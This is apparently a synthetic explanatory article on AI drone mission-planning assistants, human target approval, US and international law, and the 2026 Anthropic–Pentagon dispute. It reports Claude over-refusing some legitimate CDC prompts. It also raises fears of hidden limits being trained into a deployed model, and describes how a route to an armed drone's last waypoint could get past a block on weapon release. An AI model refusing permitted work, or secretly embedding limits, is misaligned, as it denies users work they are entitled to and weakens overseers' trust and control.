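# Military drone mission-planning assistants: barring autonomous strikes and sending target decisions to humans

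## What a drone mission-planning assistant does, and where decisions on force are made

A drone mission-planning assistant is artificial intelligence (AI) software that helps military staff plan the flights of uncrewed aircraft. It proposes routes, tasks for cameras and other sensors, and courses of action, and it has no authority of its own to use force. It is a kind of decision-support system, which is software that gathers information, analyses it or makes recommendations for a person who decides.

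Military interest in such software grew out of drone video. The Pentagon started Project Maven, its programme to bring AI to the forces, in 2017. At the time, analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone feeds for small anomalies, according to *Written Statement for the Record* by Cameron Stanley (2026), the head of the Pentagon's AI office, to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. Maven's engineers wrote software to search the video and alert an analyst when an object of interest appeared. Tools from the same programme are now used from that alert through the choice of an aircraft to the order to strike.

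Four constraints keep a planning assistant short of that last step:

- It may not use force. Nothing it produces can release a weapon or send an armed drone into something.
- It must send every proposed target to a person with authority to decide.
- It must check each plan against the positions of friendly forces, allies included.
- When a person sets aside one of its warnings or recommendations, a record must remain that nobody can alter unnoticed.

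No public document describes a fielded system with all four parts. Armed forces have fielded some of them, and researchers have built others for civil drones. The combined design is inferred from these military and civil systems.

### One mission, from task to debrief

In an invented case, nation A flies an armed surveillance drone with orders to watch a road that crosses a bridge. Its ally, nation B, has a foot patrol nearby. During the flight, the camera shows a truck at the bridge, a detector (image-recognition software) labels it a rocket launcher, and an officer asks the assistant to replan. The assistant does most of its work before the truck appears.

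| Step | The assistant receives | It produces | People decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasking | The order: area, times, aircraft, what to look for | A structured task | Whether the task matches the order |
| Route | The task, the drone's range, weather, terrain, closed airspace | Waypoints, with alternatives | Which route to fly |
| Sensor plan | The places to watch and the camera's limits | Orbits and a viewing schedule | What to watch first |
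| Airspace request | The chosen route and orbits | A draft request for heights, corridors and times | Whether to grant the airspace |
| Briefing | The approved plan and any special instructions | Maps, timings, draft slides | Whether the crew accepts the plan |
| Flight | Position, fuel, engine data, detections from video | Alerts when the flight departs from the plan | Whether to intervene |
| Replanning | A new task, hazard or detection | A revised route and sensor plan | Whether to adopt the revision |
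| Assessment | Video, flight log, crew reports | A draft mission report | What happened and what should follow |

No armed force has published this sequence for a single assistant. The sequence's military steps follow the American joint air tasking cycle, the procedure by which a headquarters turns a commander's guidance into a day of flights. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes the 72 hours the cycle takes before the first aircraft leaves. The first 12 hours are for guidance. Over the next 24, staff develop proposed targets and rank them in a list. Planners begin matching weapons, aircraft and crews to that list before it is finished, and this produces a master attack plan. In the last stage, from 18 to 12 hours before execution, staff issue an air tasking order with each flight's callsign, times and frequencies, a set of special instructions, and an airspace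 control order that fixes corridors, altitudes and restricted areas. Staff then use reports from the flights to help compile the next target list.

Staff have done much of this in spreadsheets and slides, and the copies stop matching. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a target that moves to the no-strike list while another headquarters still works from the old version. They propose AI software that would hold everything in one place, but say that it does not exist. They expect it to do some steps much better than others. Scheduling aircraft resembles the routing that parcel companies do, whereas choosing the right weapon for a target still needs experienced people.

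A 72-hour planning cycle is too slow for a target such as a truck at a bridge, so American forces handle unexpected targets through a separate process, dynamic targeting, with a small number of aircraft on call. Replanning in flight therefore compresses into minutes the checks that a staff would otherwise spread over days. This is when the assistant is most useful and when limits on it matter most.

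### From plain language to a flight path

Civil research shows in more detail how the software side can work. Yuan, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Generation LLM for UAV*, built a planner in which a pilot types an instruction and a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, extracts the start, the destination and the places to visit. Conventional algorithms do the rest. They first choose a route, an ordered list of places:

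route = [v₁, v₂, …, vₙ]

A path planner then inserts waypoints between each pair of places, so the stretch from v₁ to v₂ becomes v₁, p₁, p₂, …, v₂. Finally, a control platform replaces each place with a flight pattern, such as a landing circuit or an orbit over a point of interest, and the autopilot can fly the result. The pilot approves each stage before starting the next, and a safety pilot watches the flight.

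The language model picks out only the kinds of detail that the designers listed in advance, so it can lose other information. Yuan and colleagues give the example that the instruction "this is an urgent medicine delivery" would not change the route, because the system has no field for urgency. A military version with the same design could drop a commander's restriction and produce a plan that would still look complete.

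Yuan and colleagues rank their system at the bottom of a five-level scale:

1. **Parser.** The model extracts the details of the task, and other software plans the flight.
2. **Route planner.** The model chooses the sequence of places.
3. **Path planner.** The model sets the waypoints, altitude included, and must apply aviation rules.
4. **Executor.** The model produces the full trajectory with take-off and landing patterns and controls the flight remotely. Only a safety pilot remains.
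5. **Autopilot.** The model completes the mission without further human intervention, though it should explain its actions and ask for help when conditions become difficult.

The scale measures how much of the flying the model takes over. It doesn't cover the use of force, since these are cargo and patrol flights, so a military buyer learns little from the autonomy level alone about who controls a weapon. Even a Level 1 parser could start an attack by misreading a sentence if it were connected to a weapon's release, while a drone at Level 5 could be unarmed.

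Developers of civil drones are cautious about letting a language model control the aircraft. In *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects*, Chen, Que and colleagues (2025) sorted the uses of language models in drone research into nine tasks, from reading commands to writing reports, and surveyed 52 practitioners in 15 countries. About 83 percent preferred a model that assists on board to one with direct control, and none of the nine tasks reached three on a five-point scale of technical maturity. The sample is small, and the respondents build civil systems.

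How a planner represents danger also matters. Han, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch*, a survey of software that assigns and routes fleets of civil drones, express the planning problem as a sum to minimise:

J = λ₁ · time + λ₂ · energy + … + λ₄ · risk + …

Each λ is a weight that someone chooses, and in such a sum a large enough saving in time can outweigh an increase in risk. Han and colleagues instead set a minimum distance between two drones, and a plan that breaks it at any moment is invalid, whatever its other advantages. Yuan and colleagues treat restricted airspace as a weighted penalty, and for one demonstration they set the planner to favour a short path over avoiding weather and restricted zones. That may be tolerable in a demonstration, but the third constraint needs a fixed limit. If the planner at the bridge treated the risk to nation B's patrol as a weighted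 penalty, a large enough fuel saving could lead it to choose a route that endangers the patrol.

### Maven Smart System

The best-documented military system similar to such an assistant is Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and is now the Pentagon's main AI-enabled software for intelligence and targeting. The most detailed public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. It draws on official demonstrations, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, and unpublished documents from Palantir, the company that integrates the system. According to Manson, the US command for the Middle East fed data from 179 sources into Maven in 2024. The software puts drone video, satellite images, signals intelligence and the locations of friendly units on one map.

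In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a detection becomes a strike in a few steps. A computer-vision model finds an object in live video, and a yellow box appears around it. Analysts are responsible for checking such labels. A user selects the detection as a target, and the software suggests and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, chooses one, orders the strike and watches the effect through the same sensors. Selecting the detection is the step closest to a target nomination, a proposal that commanders consider a person or object for attack. CSIS describes one user doing all of this and does not say who else must agree before the strike is ordered.

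Before Maven, according to Stanley, staff did this work across eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand. This was slow, but a person handled every transfer between the sensor and the weapon. Maven removes most of those transfers. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that, once a human approves, Maven sends target information and fire orders directly to artillery units. An assistant that obeys the first constraint would have no such path from software to weapon, even with human approval.

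Stanley told Congress in May 2026 that Maven had more than 50,000 users. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000, but it projected that figure from 20,000 users in May 2025 using Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months, so the official count is safer to rely on. NATO also uses Maven. A senior officer at the NATO Joint Warfare Centre said the alliance's operational command and training headquarters use it.

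The evidence is thinner for Maven's language-model functions. According to CSIS's summary, Palantir's documents list separate tools for working with uploaded documents, providing interactive assistants, and building functions without writing code. In a 2023 Palantir video, an analyst asks for courses of action in ordinary English, but the video showed planned capabilities. A Palantir blog post from March 2026 describes a use closer to drone mission planning, in which detections from drone sensors went into Maven and an AI agent suggested next steps. These examples all come from the supplier, but Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, offers some support. He told Manson that language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action.

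### The Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced a further layer of software, Agent Network. An AI agent is a program that carries out a multi-step task for a user. In *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) describe agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. Stanley's office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, supply technology. The department says the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

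The announcement leaves open who does most of the work between scanning data and selecting a target. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the first uses include "predictive targeting", with people in supervisory roles. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which Stanley runs, gives the scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. If an agent picks out and ranks five likely launch sites, a commander still makes the selection, but from a list that the software has already narrowed. The announcement promises testing and oversight but does not explain how the restriction would be enforced. A later announcement, dated 18 November 2026 and carried by Soldier Systems Daily (2026), renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office.

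Suppliers go further in their forecasts. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, written for the company Scale AI, Tadross and Jonker (2026) promise agents that will run thousands of simulations overnight to test courses of action, and plans that repair themselves as the battlefield changes. They present both as work in development. They also expect the human commander to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

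A person in the loop must approve each action before it happens, while a person on the loop monitors the system and can stop it. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without publishing it. Bloomberg journalists who saw the text reported, in an article republished by NDTV, that it describes human initiation as current practice and also describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true only if those future systems are not yet in use, or if some operational decisions do not count as "critical".

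### Where planning ends at the bridge

The officer's request to replan can mean several things. If the officer wants to keep the truck in view, the assistant has to work out a new orbit and camera angle, taking into account the remaining fuel, a change to the airspace request, and the distance from nation B's patrol. This is ordinary flight planning, even though the drone carries weapons.

The detector's label does not change this. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that image classifiers can give a wrong answer with high confidence, and a truck carrying pipes might well look like a rocket launcher from above. Positive identification is a stricter standard. It requires reasonable certainty, under the rules in force, that the object is a lawful military target. The assistant can collect relevant evidence, such as earlier images or a second sensor's view, but it does not decide whether that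 standard is met.

Proposing the truck for attack is a nomination, and planning ends there. Under the second constraint, the software then stops work on the matter and passes it, with the evidence, to a person authorized to decide. The decision on force begins when that person considers target designation, which is the decision to treat the truck as a target. (Aircrews also speak of laser designation, which means marking an object with a laser beam.) Approving an attack is a further decision, made by the engagement authority, the person empowered to do so under the rules in force. Kinetic action is the physical force that may follow, such as the release of a missile.

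Some requests fall on both sides of that line. The officer might ask for the best position from which to fire at the truck. The assistant would return an ordinary list of waypoints, but it would have planned them for an attack that nobody has approved. In the air tasking cycle, staff choose weapons for targets that others have already proposed and ranked. The same order makes sense in flight, so the assistant should hold such a request until a person has designated the truck. A route can also be the attack itself, as when an armed drone is steered into the truck. That is a kinetic action, but the path planner treats the truck as the last waypoint, so software that blocks only the missile-release command would allow the route.

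The bridge example also shows the difference between approving an attack and monitoring one. Suppose the officer turns away for a minute to answer a call from nation B. The drone keeps circling if the attack needs the officer's approval, but it may fire its missile before the call ends if the officer's role is only to stop an attack that the software has begun.

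## Which laws and policies require human judgment, and whether they reach planning software

The law of armed conflict and the policy of the officer's country determine whether the officer at the bridge must approve an attack or may just monitor it. The law places duties on the people who plan and order attacks. The best-known national policy is the American directive on autonomous weapons. Neither names planning software as a category, so what they require of an assistant depends on what the software does and what it controls.

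### Duties in the law of armed conflict

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the main rules on attacks. Most NATO members are parties. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts distinction and proportionality as binding law. Four of the treaty's articles matter for the bridge.

| Article | Duty | Question at the bridge |
|---|---|---|
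| 48 | Distinguish civilians and civilian objects from military ones, and attack only the military ones (distinction) | Is the truck a rocket launcher or a load of pipes? |
| 51 | Make no indiscriminate attack, including one whose expected civilian harm would be excessive for the military advantage anticipated (proportionality) | Who else is on the bridge, and what would destroying the truck achieve? |
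| 57 | Verify the target, choose means that limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it proves unlawful (precautions) | Would a second look settle what the truck is? |
| 36 | Determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break the law in some or all circumstances (weapons review) | Did nation A's lawyers examine the drone and its software before anyone used them? |

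Article 57 places these duties on people, "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), says the commander remains responsible for making sure that force is lawful, because nobody can hold a machine accountable for a violation. KPBS reported her comments in *Killer robots* (2026), a report from the Geneva arms talks.

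Article 57's duty to verify the target covers those who "plan" an attack, which includes staff who use an assistant to prepare one. The duty applies before anyone considers firing, and an error in the software does not relieve staff of it.

Better software can increase what the law requires. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything "feasible", which states generally read as what is practicable in the circumstances at the time. If nation A's assistant can find an orbit that gives a clear side view of the truck within two minutes, a second look becomes feasible. An officer who fires without that second look would need a good reason, such as signs that the launcher was about to fire.

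Proportionality is harder to automate. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, yet Article 51 requires comparing them in each attack. A planner that scores plans by a weighted sum could include a term for civilian harm, but an engineer would have set the weight months before the attack, without knowing anything about the target or the people near it.

Article 36 might apply to the assistant as well as to the drone. An armed drone is plainly a weapon, and a program that only draws routes on a map is not. Software that ranks targets is a less clear case, but a lawyer could reasonably call its use a new method of warfare because it changes how a force attacks. A cautious government would review the drone and the planner together, since the planner affects where the drone goes and what its crew sees.

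### Whether the law forbids machine selection of targets

Protocol I does not contain the phrase "human control". States agree that its duties fall on people but disagree about whether that rules out weapons that choose their own targets.

The Red Cross makes an ethical argument and a practical one. Hinds told KPBS that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm crosses a moral red line, and that better technology cannot fix this. The practical argument is that an autonomous weapon can be "unpredictable", whereas a bullet follows a predictable path, according to an ICRC statement in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will hit cannot judge beforehand whether the attack is proportionate. An ICRC adviser also warned that such systems do not understand context as people do and run a high risk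 of misidentifying targets, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

In a joint appeal, the ICRC and the United Nations warned that responsibility for errors and breaches could become harder to establish. The commander may remain formally responsible, but a court would still have to decide what the commander could have known about the weapon's behaviour.

The United States argues that existing law is enough. Its working paper *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) called the law of war "a robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons later adopted eleven guiding principles. *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) discusses the first, which is that humanitarian law continues to apply fully to all weapon systems. In a later submission, the United States said it had considered a working definition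 of autonomous weapons unnecessary for the same reason.

The United States also argues that nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate, and that appropriate use of autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians. It made both claims in a working paper of 4 November 2026, which Edwards (2026) quotes in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. Autonomy may well reduce that risk for some weapons, since a missile that follows a target accurately is less likely to hit the house next door. But accurate tracking doesn't protect civilians if a detector has mistaken a load of pipes for a rocket launcher.

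Much of the dispute is about when a person must make the judgment and what it must cover. If a commander studies the video and approves an attack on a particular truck, both sides would accept that a person has selected the target. If the commander instead sends an armed drone to attack any rocket launcher it finds on the road before noon, the commander has chosen only a category of target, and the detector's output determines which vehicles belong to it. The American position may allow this if the commander has good grounds to expect that the weapon will hit launchers and spare civilians. The Red Cross doubts that a commander can have such grounds when the weapon's behaviour is hard to predict.

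Protocol I partly supports each side. It sets no limit on how far ahead of an attack a person can make the judgment, which helps the American case. But it requires forces to suspend an attack if the target turns out to be civilian, which is difficult if nobody is watching. The ICRC's request for a new treaty suggests that the present rules do not clearly forbid all target selection by machines, although the treaty's supporters could reply that it would spell out what the law already implies.

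### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy is more specific about weapons. The main text is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a version from 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing by Congress's own research staff, explains that the definitions depend on the operator's role in choosing targets, whatever the sophistication of the technology:

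- An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can do the same, but with a person on the loop who can stop it.
- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. A "fire and forget" missile that steers itself to such a target belongs here.

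The directive's central requirement is that all these weapons allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase sets no fixed minimum. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government calls "appropriate" a flexible term and says that the right level can differ between weapons, and even between functions of the same weapon. Human judgment can consist of decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not have to mean manual control.

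Other parts of the directive are firmer. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intends. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. Its controls must show trained operators which actions they need to take and which the system will take. Developers must test the hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an enemy who takes countermeasures.

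Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering give the first approval, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The same review applies when a developer makes an existing non-autonomous weapon autonomous, or changes an approved weapon's algorithms, missions or targets so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

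The U.S. Department of Defense exempts several kinds of weapon from this review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they select only equipment as targets.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones or uncrewed vessels, again if they select only equipment.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

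The directive therefore sets out how officials may approve autonomous weapons rather than banning them. It lets some proceed without senior review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The Congressional Research Service states that, contrary to a number of news reports, American policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed any.

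Congress requires the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and to report each year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The defence act for fiscal 2026 added a requirement to notify Congress of any waiver. None of these laws requires a person to approve an individual attack.

### Whether a planner linked to an armed drone falls inside

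The directive excludes unarmed platforms, as well as autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The first exclusion does not help nation A, because its drone carries missiles. The second could cover the planner, depending on its connection to the aircraft. If nation A were the United States, the likely results would be these:

| What the planner does | Likely position under the directive |
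|---|---|
| Shows staff a route, which they enter into the drone's controls | The planner is outside, because it is not a weapon system |
| Sends waypoints to an unarmed drone | Both are outside |
| Sends waypoints to an armed drone, whose crew selects the target and fires | The drone may be inside as a semi-autonomous weapon, and the planner's status is unclear |
| Selects the truck, and the drone fires unless the officer stops it | Inside, as part of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon |
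| Selects the truck, and the drone fires with nobody monitoring | Inside, as part of an autonomous weapon |

This is an interpretation of the directive's scope, and the Pentagon has published no ruling on such a case. The row with an armed drone and a human crew is the hardest to classify. A supplier could argue that the planner is an office tool that happens to send files to an aircraft. A weapons lawyer could reply that the planner is part of the weapon system because the drone cannot carry out its mission without the waypoints. The type of missile also matters, because the U.S. Department of Defense excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example with a laser.

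The directive more clearly applies if engineers connect the planner to target selection and weapon release. That would turn a crewed weapon into an autonomous one, which requires senior approval before formal development starts, so a developer could not treat the connection as a routine software update.

The exemption for defending drones may offer a way around the review. A rocket launcher that fires at ground targets doesn't threaten nation A's drone. But if the detector labels the truck an anti-aircraft launcher, an operator-supervised mode that attacks such launchers to protect the drone might qualify for the exemption. The mode would have to select only equipment as targets, but its attack would also kill the truck's crew.

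A standalone planner can influence a strike by narrowing the officer's choice of targets, yet not come under the directive. If it lists a farm as a launch site and the officer picks it, a person has selected the target, and the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous. The rules for the weapon's controls do not require anyone to check how an outside program compiled the list. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap and favours updating the definitions. A better definition of a weapon would not address this case unless it also covered software that proposes targets.

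Broader policies do cover planning software. The Pentagon's 2020 AI ethical principles, which the directive repeats, apply to the department's AI capabilities in general. They call for systems that relevant staff can understand and audit, with well-defined uses and a way to switch them off. In 2023 the United States also launched a declaration whose ten measures cover "the full range of military applications of AI", which includes planning software. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, according to the Congressional Research Service. It is a political commitment and is not legally binding.

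The four constraints on the assistant are therefore stricter than American policy. The Pentagon may approve a weapon that selects its own targets, whereas the assistant may never use force. The directive calls for auditable systems but does not specify a tamper-evident log of overrides. It is also meant to prevent unintended attacks, such as one on nation B's patrol, but it does not require checking every plan against friendly positions. A force that wants these limits has to put them in its own orders, contracts and software.

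### American policy and legislation in 2026

The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI initiates actions, but it does not replace Directive 3000.09. The directive requires the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to write joint doctrine on autonomous weapons that is consistent with it. If "initiates actions" means that AI selects and attacks a target, the weapon needs senior review unless an exemption or waiver applies. If it means that AI starts a search or proposes a target, the directive may not apply.

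In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The deadline passed by the end of September, and no published update has come to light, though an unpublished one may exist. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees of changes, so they could learn of a revision before the public does. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version remains the best public guide.

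The Pentagon has been reorganising its drone programmes. On 30 September Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a single command for autonomous warfare. An internal memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 for the command to begin initial operations, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Army guidance calls for faster fielding of "autonomous fires" ("fires" are attacks with artillery, missiles and similar weapons) and other uncrewed systems by fiscal 2028, as National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports.

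Any of these weapons that select their own targets would need senior approval before development and again before fielding. A deadline that close could make the waiver attractive, and the new duty to tell Congress about waivers would then matter more.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command in its defence bill for fiscal 2027. Section 917 would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line, career fields and authority over operational tests. In October, according to the National Law Review, only the Senate's version contained the provision, and it was uncertain whether the final act would include it. This still appeared undecided at the end of November. According to the memo that Vincent obtained, talks with Congress about the command's powers were planned by 31 December, and the secretary could delegate existing authorities if no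 legislation passed. Section 917 concerns how forces are organised and does not settle who must approve an attack.

Press accounts say the fiscal 2026 defence act sets a stronger rule by calling targeting and launch authorisation "inherently governmental". This needs to be confirmed in the statute, since the Congressional Research Service's March 2026 primer mentions only the act's requirement to report waivers. Even if the act uses the phrase, its effect may be narrower than it appears, because in American contracting law an inherently governmental function is one that public officials must perform instead of contractors. Such a rule would keep a company such as Palantir from authorising a launch, but it would not by itself stop the government from giving the decision to software it runs.

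### The UN conference of November 2026

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as those that strike indiscriminately. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on a protocol. They held their five-yearly review conference in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to the early hours of 21 November.

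*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution in October calling for negotiations on an instrument. Counts of support vary because they measure different things. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots told Edwards that 130 countries favour a legally binding instrument and more than 70 are ready to negotiate, while about a dozen oppose a binding text.

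Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch those negotiations. The ICRC (2026) had asked for the same step in August, with the goal of a new protocol. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. At the bridge, a weapon that selected trucks might fall outside the ban on targeting people, even though the truck has a driver, and still face restrictions.

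The United States proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument. According to Edwards, it argued that countries could adopt and update non-binding rules faster as technology changed, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes because it would bind only the countries that ratified it. The second point is a real weakness, since a protocol without the main military powers would not bind the forces most likely to field these weapons, but a non-binding text has the same weakness.

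Russia also opposed binding rules, and on the first day it blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end. No other state supported the demand, IBTimes UK reports, yet the session had to adjourn. The convention works by consensus, so one government can stop a decision that nearly all the others want.

The compromise gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and told reporters that a binding treaty remained possible, according to A News. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", the Los Angeles Times reports. The compromise is closer to the American proposal in substance, since it commits nobody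 to binding rules, but it gives the experts less than half the time the United States wanted.

Negotiations can begin without consensus. In a campaign paper, Stop Killer Robots (2026) points to Article 8 of the convention, which lets any party or group of parties propose a protocol in writing. The UN secretary-general then asks all parties for their views, and if a majority (at least 65) agree, a negotiating conference open to every state follows. The 70 or more countries the campaign counts as ready could be enough, provided at least 65 of them are parties and willing to proceed over American and Russian objections.

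An eventual agreement may not cover planning software. ThePrint reports that the draft experts had been discussing in Geneva calls for "context appropriate human judgment and control" over systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Such a rule would cover a drone that picked out the truck at the bridge and fired at it, but not an assistant that only proposed the truck to an officer, even if the officer approved every proposal within seconds.

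## Whether an AI supplier can forbid autonomous strikes

An AI supplier can refuse to sell a model for autonomous strikes and can prohibit that use in a contract. But once the model runs on a military's classified network, the supplier may be unable to detect or stop a violation. Much of the detail appears in court papers from a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

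### Where a supplier can set limits

Suppose the assistant at the bridge uses a commercial language model. The supplier could set limits in the contract, usually through a usage policy that lists forbidden uses. It could train the model to refuse some requests. It could also control access to the model, monitor its use and withdraw the service.

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed account of how these limits work on military systems. It concerns Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers. Much of the technical evidence came from Anthropic's head of public sector, and the government did not rebut it.

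| Limit | On a commercial service | On Claude Gov after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Customers agree not to use the model for listed purposes | A separate policy with fewer restrictions, which Anthropic has no technical means to enforce |
| Training | The model may refuse a request | The training remains in the model, which does not change after deployment |
| Monitoring | Software detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | Software records risk scores that Anthropic cannot read, and it cannot intervene |
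| Withdrawal | The supplier can cut off a customer | Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model |

Training is the only one of these limits that still affects what the model does on the military's network. It can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government and its partners to fix the problem.

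A trained refusal also depends on the information in the request. If the officer asks for an orbit over the bridge, the request does not show whether other software will use that orbit to fire a missile. A model trained to refuse strike orders might still identify which of five vehicles most resembles a rocket launcher, and a separate program could then designate that vehicle as a target. Permission checks outside the model do not depend on how the model interprets the request.

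Anthropic has to train a replacement to change a deployed Claude model, because it cannot update the model like ordinary software. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test the replacement before the Pentagon approves it for operations. A supplier that learned of a forbidden strike could therefore refuse to deliver the next model, but the old one would keep running.

How much NSPM-11 can change depends partly on whether the supplier can reach the model. The June 2026 memorandum, which also ordered the update of Directive 3000.09, has clauses on terminating contracts and on suppliers disabling systems. A rule against disabling a system adds little where the supplier cannot reach the model. It matters more where the supplier hosts the model, or where the software stops working when a licence expires. Terminating a contract lets the government drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but does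 not make the supplier accept new ones.

### How the dispute began

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work came to permit foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

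In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Hegseth ordered staff to put "any lawful use" terms into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

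Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The threats were inconsistent because they implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential. On 26 February Amodei publicly refused, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

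The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later Hegseth directed his department to make the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave Pentagon components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

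Negotiations continued nonetheless. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led them for the Pentagon, had called Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat in the memo he wrote to justify the designation. On 4 March he emailed Amodei about draft contract language, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic offered its models at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, for as long as the transition required and the government allowed.

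Michael's account of the danger changed once the case reached court. On 17 March he declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from model updates. Anthropic's lawyers stressed this change in a filing quoted in Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. They said the government had abandoned a false claim of an "operational veto" and now feared hidden limits that Anthropic might train into a model before delivery.

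The later fear is technically more plausible because, although the Pentagon tests each model, no set of test prompts covers everything officers might ask. Still, the fact that Anthropic openly insists on two limits is weak evidence that it would secretly add a third.

### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had used two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The courts reached opposite results.

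| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Finding on motive | Retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism | A response to its refusal of a contract term |

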